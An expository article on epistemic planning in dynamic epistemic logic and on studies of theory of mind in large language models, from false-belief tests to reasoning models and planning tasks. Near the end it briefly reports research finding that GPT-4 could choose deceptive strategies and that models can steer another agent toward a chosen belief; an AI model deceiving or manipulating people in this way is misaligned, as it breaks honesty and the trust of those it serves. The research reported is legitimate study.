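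The second task takes place on a grid marked on the floor with barricade tape. The robot and the human must each reach a destination, but a cell has room for only one of them, neither knows exactly where the other is going, and they cannot talk about it. The logic assumes that only one agent acts at a time, so the robot signals the human's turn by turning its lights green.

The numbers in the paper concern the planner's speed. It has no trial counts or success rates for the work with people, so the robot tasks are demonstrations that the system can run, and don't show that people find it helpful. The planner's main new component merges worlds that no formula can tell apart and always gives equivalent states an identical form, which makes it quick to check whether the search has reached a state before. The benefit of merging depends on the problem:

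- **Coin flips.** Two agents take turns to flip a coin, and only the one who flips sees the result. The new planner keeps the state at two worlds however many flips there are. In the 2017 planner the number doubles with every flip.
- **Pathfinding.** The 2017 planner was faster on small grids, but it ran out of time, after 48 hours, on the three largest problems. The new planner was 19 times faster on what was apparently the largest problem that both finished. Merging did not contribute to this, because these problems contain nothing to merge. A version without it was faster still.

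The most serious limitation of the 2021 paper's general planner, which Bolander and colleagues acknowledge, is that it works with knowledge instead of belief. In its logic, everyone always considers the actual world possible, so people can be ignorant but never wrong. It can represent a woman who does not know where her glasses are, but not Sally's false belief. The 2020 paper handles false beliefs but has no general planner.

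### How hard is the planning?

Epistemic planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every task whether a plan exists. Bolander's tutorial explains why with the puzzle of two generals who can communicate only through a messenger the enemy may catch. General a sends word of an attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, general b knows about the attack, but a does not know that b knows. If b sends back a confirmation and it arrives, a knows that b knows, but b cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived.

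Each arriving message adds one world to a chain of worlds, and the chain can grow without limit. Bolander adds an action that shortens it by one. A planner with both actions can use the length of the chain as a counter, and a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program. So no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any program will ever stop, which is known to be impossible.

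Whether planning is decidable depends on the *modal depth* of the actions' conditions and effects. A formula's modal depth is the number of belief or knowledge operators nested inside each other, so "the cube is in box 1" has depth 0 and "Anne believes that Sally believes it is in box 1" has depth 2. Planning is decidable if all conditions and effects have depth 0, as they do in the cube example.

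In 2023 Bolander listed one case as open, in which conditions have depth at most 1 and actions change only what people know, not the physical facts. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves that this case is undecidable too. The proof translates an undecidable puzzle into a planning problem. Each domino in the puzzle has a string of symbols on each half, and the player has to find a row of dominoes that reads the same along the top and the bottom. The plan first builds the two strings as chains of worlds and then deletes matching symbols from their ends, so a plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Together with the earlier results, this means that planning is undecidable in general if conditions can mention even a single agent's knowledge.

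A robot can still find plans in practice. Undecidability means that when no plan exists, its search may never end.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

Another way to control the problem is to leave the actions alone and limit how deeply the planner reasons. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning (Preprint)*, simplify each state so that it is accurate only for formulas up to depth k. Applying an action whose conditions have depth c can use up c levels of that accuracy, and enough must remain at the end to check the goal. For a plan of up to u actions and a goal of depth o, the planner is therefore certain to find a plan, if there is one, when

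k ≥ cu + o.

With c = 1, u = 3 and o = 2, this gives k = 5. Each of the three actions reduces the accuracy by 1, from 5 down to 2, which is just enough for a goal about what one person believes another believes. A lower k may also work, because some simplifications lose nothing. Any plan the algorithm returns is correct, whatever the value of k. In practice the planner starts with k equal to the depth of the goal and raises it until it finds a plan.

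Planning can still take extremely long in the worst case. The upper bound on running time is a tower of k + 1 exponentials, or six for k = 5. Planning is tractable in theory if the number of agents, the number of basic facts, c, u and o all have fixed limits, but removing any of the five limits makes it intractable.

Low bounds can save a lot of time, though. In a test they designed to show the method's strengths, one agent must turn on a row of switches, each watched by a different supervisor. The goal does not mention anyone's beliefs, so k = 0 is enough and every state shrinks to a single world. With eight switches, their planner took 16 seconds, compared with five minutes for a standard search. With nine, it took three minutes, and the standard search had not finished after 30 minutes. The planner was also consistently faster on a small set of established benchmarks.

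In *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) object to a different way of making DEL planning manageable, which is to restrict the actions. Several restricted versions are PSPACE-complete, no harder than classical planning, but they typically exclude actions that make anyone more uncertain. They therefore cannot model most false-belief tasks, in which someone has to miss something. This is a strong objection to using those versions for Bolander's purpose. It does not apply to depth-bounded planning, which still allows Anne to move the marble unseen but has a far higher worst-case complexity.

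Their own alternative instead allows beliefs only up to second order and keeps planning PSPACE-complete. It covers the Sally-Anne test and a version of the chocolate task, and it lets Sally correct her belief if she looks through the window after Anne has moved the marble. But it cannot represent Anne seeing that Sally isn't watching the marble unless Anne also knows whether Sally's belief about it is true, false or missing.

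## Bolander on language models and theory of mind, 2023–2026

Before an epistemic planner can be used, someone must describe the situation in logic, including what each person believes at the start and who observes each action. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions about the Sally-Anne story from an ordinary-language version, without that description. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was reasonable to ask why anyone should still program the reasoning by hand.

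### What Bolander has said

In a July 2023 talk at the logic conference WoLLIC, Bolander presented the design of his robot, which uses neural networks for perception, and dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) and planning for reasoning. On the next slide he asked, "Why not just make ChatGPT or GPT-4 do it all?" He added that "GPT-4 can do amazing things", and gave the example of a request for a picture of the logician Kurt Gödel in TikZ, a language for describing drawings in code.

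Bolander gave a revised version of the talk at another logic conference, LORI, on 26 October. This time he followed the robot's design with the word "But..." and a diagram of some people, a room and an elephant, which presumably stood for GPT-4. GPT-4 had produced the diagram when he asked it for a TikZ illustration of the elephant in the room.

In both talks he then turned to which planning problems are decidable. The wording of the slides leaves his own question open, and his two examples are about drawing, which doesn't test whether GPT-4 can keep track of what people believe.

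Bolander does not appear to have published a direct verdict on theory of mind in LLMs since then. He came closest in a March 2024 interview with DTU, *Development happens faster than ever but how far have we come*. He called ChatGPT "too good to ignore", thought that AI was only at its beginning, and said that nobody really knows its limitations. Asked about the next five or ten years, he talked about household robots. He said that robots work well in restricted settings such as Amazon's warehouses, but that a robot in the wider world "must be able to understand people and conform to human norms". He had made the same argument for years using the hospital robot TUG. He didn't say whether an LLM could give a robot that understanding.

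Bolander (2026) returned to household robots in *Humanoide robotter*, a May 2026 article for the Danish science site Videnskab.dk. He writes that they are still hard to build partly because a robot has to find its way around our world flexibly and robustly. That problem would remain even if an LLM understood people perfectly. He also warns readers not to ask Pepper, the robot from his own experiments, to carry anything much heavier than a table-tennis ball.

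He has meanwhile continued to publish on DEL, including the depth-bounded planner in 2024 and the logic of attention in 2025. This doesn't necessarily reflect a view of LLMs, since he could have many reasons for continuing that work.

Others have tested how well LLMs reason about beliefs. To take over the reasoning half of Bolander's robot, an LLM would have to answer correctly about who believes what, keep doing so when the story changes, and choose actions that take those beliefs into account. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

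### Passing the test

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, ran the best-known early study and first posted it in February 2023. In its later form, Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave eleven LLMs 40 false-belief tasks. Each task contained eight short scenarios:

- one in which a person has a false belief;
- three closely matched controls in which the person's belief is true;
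- a reversed version of each of these four.

The controls are meant to detect a model that has learned only that the person in this kind of story is always wrong. The reversals should detect one that just tends to choose a particular word. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. Random guessing between two answers would achieve that about once in 65,000 attempts.

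Smaller and older models solved no tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023, solved 20% of them. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children did.

The all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models. If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves a task with probability p¹⁶. A score of 75% then corresponds to about 98% of prompts answered correctly, and a score of 20% to about 90%. These figures are rough, because real errors probably cluster in the harder tasks. But GPT-3.5 may have answered most individual prompts correctly while failing four tasks out of five.

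Language models may have memorised the Sally-Anne test, which appears in many textbooks and papers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review how researchers dealt with this problem. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them at understanding irony, but critics objected that the tasks came from earlier publications and were probably in its training data. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis write new tasks by hand. Chen and colleagues also wrote their tasks from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on them. This result is weaker than the one in Strachan's study, but it is hard to explain as recall of published answers.

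In a profile by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Kosinski rejects the description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots" that repeat what they have read. He compares them to the human brain, which also consists of very simple parts, and asks why a silicon brain shouldn't be able to do what a human one can. This is a good reply to the claim that a neural network could never have a theory of mind, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 has one.

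In an interview on the podcast Techtopia, *Har vi allerede bevidst AI*, Kosinski also argues that learning to predict the next word in a text teaches an LLM much more than language, because of how people use words. In the Sally-Anne story, for example, keeping track of what Sally saw helps a model predict the word after "Sally looks for her marble in the". Training therefore rewards a model for representing beliefs if that is the easiest way to get the word right, but it also rewards any shortcut that works equally well on the training texts. Unusual stories are needed to tell whether a model is representing beliefs or using a shortcut.

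### The transparent bag

In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman wrote variations on standard theory-of-mind tasks. In one standard task, a person finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. She can now see the popcorn, so any child who understands the original task should find this one easier. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, often answered as though she believed the label.

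Keller and Eisenmann quote Ullman's conclusion that what LLMs have inside is "probably not Theory-of-Mind". He argued that a few failures of this kind should count for more than a high average score, since a system that understood why people hold false beliefs would not fail in this way. His objection also applies to second-order tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues found in 2023 that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order Sally-Anne test but sometimes failed reworded or altered versions.

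In 2025, Pi and colleagues examined the models' errors on Ullman's tasks and found that many came from poor knowledge of the physical world. The models failed to infer that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this in the story, many of the errors disappeared, which suggests that the models could reason about the person's belief once they were given what the person had seen.

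Bolander's robot relies on a hand-written rule for who sees whom, which is the same kind of help as telling an LLM that the bag's contents are visible. By the standard that Pi and colleagues apply, an LLM that needs this help is no worse than the robot.

The comparison is limited because Pepper, unlike an LLM, is not expected to read stories about bags. An assistant that wrongly predicts what a person will do is equally unhelpful whether it misjudges what she can see or what she believes. Pi and colleagues' findings weaken Ullman's conclusion about LLMs' internal workings, but not his evidence that LLMs are unreliable. The physical explanation may also apply less to newer models. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the trouble with transparent bags to learning about the world only from text, and many of the most powerful LLMs now also process images and video.

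### Reasoning models

All of these results on altered tasks concern models from around 2023. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models learn to do this through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested whether this training also helps with beliefs. They gave models such as GPT-5, Claude and Grok 4 the first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and two harder sets of questions. One of these, the Strange Stories test, has seven stories of increasing difficulty that involve sarcasm, misunderstandings and double bluffs. The other, the Imposing Memory test, asks about several layers of mental states, such as one character believing that another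 wants a third to wish for something. It mixes these with questions that need only a memory of the facts, so that researchers can tell whether a model has lost track of the minds or just of the plot.

They also wanted to repeat Ullman's test, but his examples had been public for years and might have been in the newer models' training data. So they wrote a new task based on the principle behind each of his alterations.

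In the Sally-Anne tests, the researchers first asked where the object really was and then what the character believed. They scored both the answer and the reasoning, and gave no points if the reasoning was wrong. For most reasoning models, they could use the steps the model had written. GPT-5 often didn't show most of its steps, so they had to ask it afterwards to explain its answer. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off entirely, so they could compare the same model with and without it.

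The reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in both the prompts and the tasks. This largely answers Ullman's objection as a description of current systems, so GPT-3.5's trouble with transparent bags is now evidence only about that model.

De Haan and colleagues think the improvement comes from reasoning models getting better at finding the correct solution, not from a new kind of reasoning about minds. They base this partly on earlier research in mathematics and programming, which found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce some of the time.

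For example, if a model without the training solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. In one sense, then, the model can already solve the problem. Training that raises the success rate of a single attempt to 95% makes the model far more reliable without extending what it can do in this sense.

Whether this improvement counts as a better theory of mind depends on what one wants it for. A psychologist who wants to know how the model represents beliefs learns little from it. But a robot that tells someone where her glasses are gets one attempt, so its owner mostly needs it to be right the first time. Bolander set aside the question of whether his reasoning engine thinks as people do, so by his own standard the improvement should matter a lot.

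De Haan and colleagues take a similar position. If a model acts as if it has a skill, they treat it as having that skill, and they use its responses to look for skills it lacks. They also point out that the written steps are an imperfect record, because models don't always include the reasoning that led to the answer. With Pepper, by contrast, one can print out the epistemic state and follow the links that produced "in box 1".

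### Logic as a checker

LLM researchers have also used DEL. De Haan and colleagues list DEL-ToM, a method that uses DEL to help a model as it answers, among the ways to improve LLMs' performance on these tasks. The LLM writes several step-by-step accounts of how each character's beliefs change over the story. A second model scores every step, and the system chooses the account with the best score. The second model learned to score steps from examples that a DEL simulator had generated and labelled automatically.

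This division of labour addresses a weakness in each method. DEL needs someone to translate the story first, whereas an LLM takes ordinary language as input. The LLM's account of the beliefs isn't guaranteed to be consistent, but the product update is good at keeping it consistent.

This guarantee is weakened, however, because the scoring model is a neural network trained on DEL's output and can make mistakes that DEL would not. A system that ran the product update directly would avoid those mistakes, but it would first need a correct translation of the story. If the LLM left out of its translation that the bag was transparent, the product update would produce the wrong belief.

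### Using beliefs to act

In Sally-Anne questions the model only observes, whereas an epistemic planner has to act on what others believe. Some of the early evidence on whether LLMs can do this comes from studies of deception, because deceiving someone on purpose requires an agent to make that person's false belief a goal. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Thilo Hagendorff, who found that GPT-4 and some other large models could choose deceptive strategies, for example when a burglar asks where an expensive object is. Choosing such a strategy takes more than predicting where Sally will look, but the model gets the whole situation in a paragraph, including what the burglar wants.

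*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Overmark, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, MindGames, in which a player has to persuade someone to change their choice. Success depends on finding out what the other person knows and wants. People scored 11% higher than o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When the researchers told the players what the other person wanted, o1-preview did better than people.

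The model could plan with information about someone's mind but was poor at getting that information. Moore and colleagues suggest that people know to ask about others' preferences because they have an implicit model of how others work. Bolander's planners would have the same difficulty as the language model, because their builders supply the initial epistemic state and the planners have no general method for finding out what a stranger believes.

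Prolific (2026), a company that recruits research participants, describes a more recent study with the University of Cambridge and Google on whether an agent can lead another agent to a particular belief through its actions alone. The researchers call this *non-conversational planning theory of mind*. They expect it to matter for assistants and teaching, and argue that question-and-answer tests cannot measure it. GPT-5 did better than the human group.

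This is very close to epistemic planning. In Bolander's notation, the goal would be a formula such as B_S t, meaning "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket", and the available actions would be moving things while she is or is not watching. A general-purpose model that beats people at such a task is a stronger challenge to Bolander's approach than anything GPT-4 did with the Sally-Anne story in 2023, because planning had distinguished his formalism from its rivals.

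It does not contradict the MindGames result, because the two studies used different models (o1-preview is the older) and different tasks. In MindGames, the player had to get information from someone through conversation. An agent could be good at arranging what others see but still fail to ask them what they want.

An LLM doesn't guarantee, as Bolander's planner does, that a plan is correct if the initial state and the actions are correct. One could let an LLM propose plans and use DEL to check them, which avoids the search that makes epistemic planning undecidable. But even checking a plan is hard in the worst case. In his October 2023 talk, Bolander cited his result with Arnaud Lequen that verifying an existing plan is tractable only with all five of the limits that make depth-bounded planning tractable.
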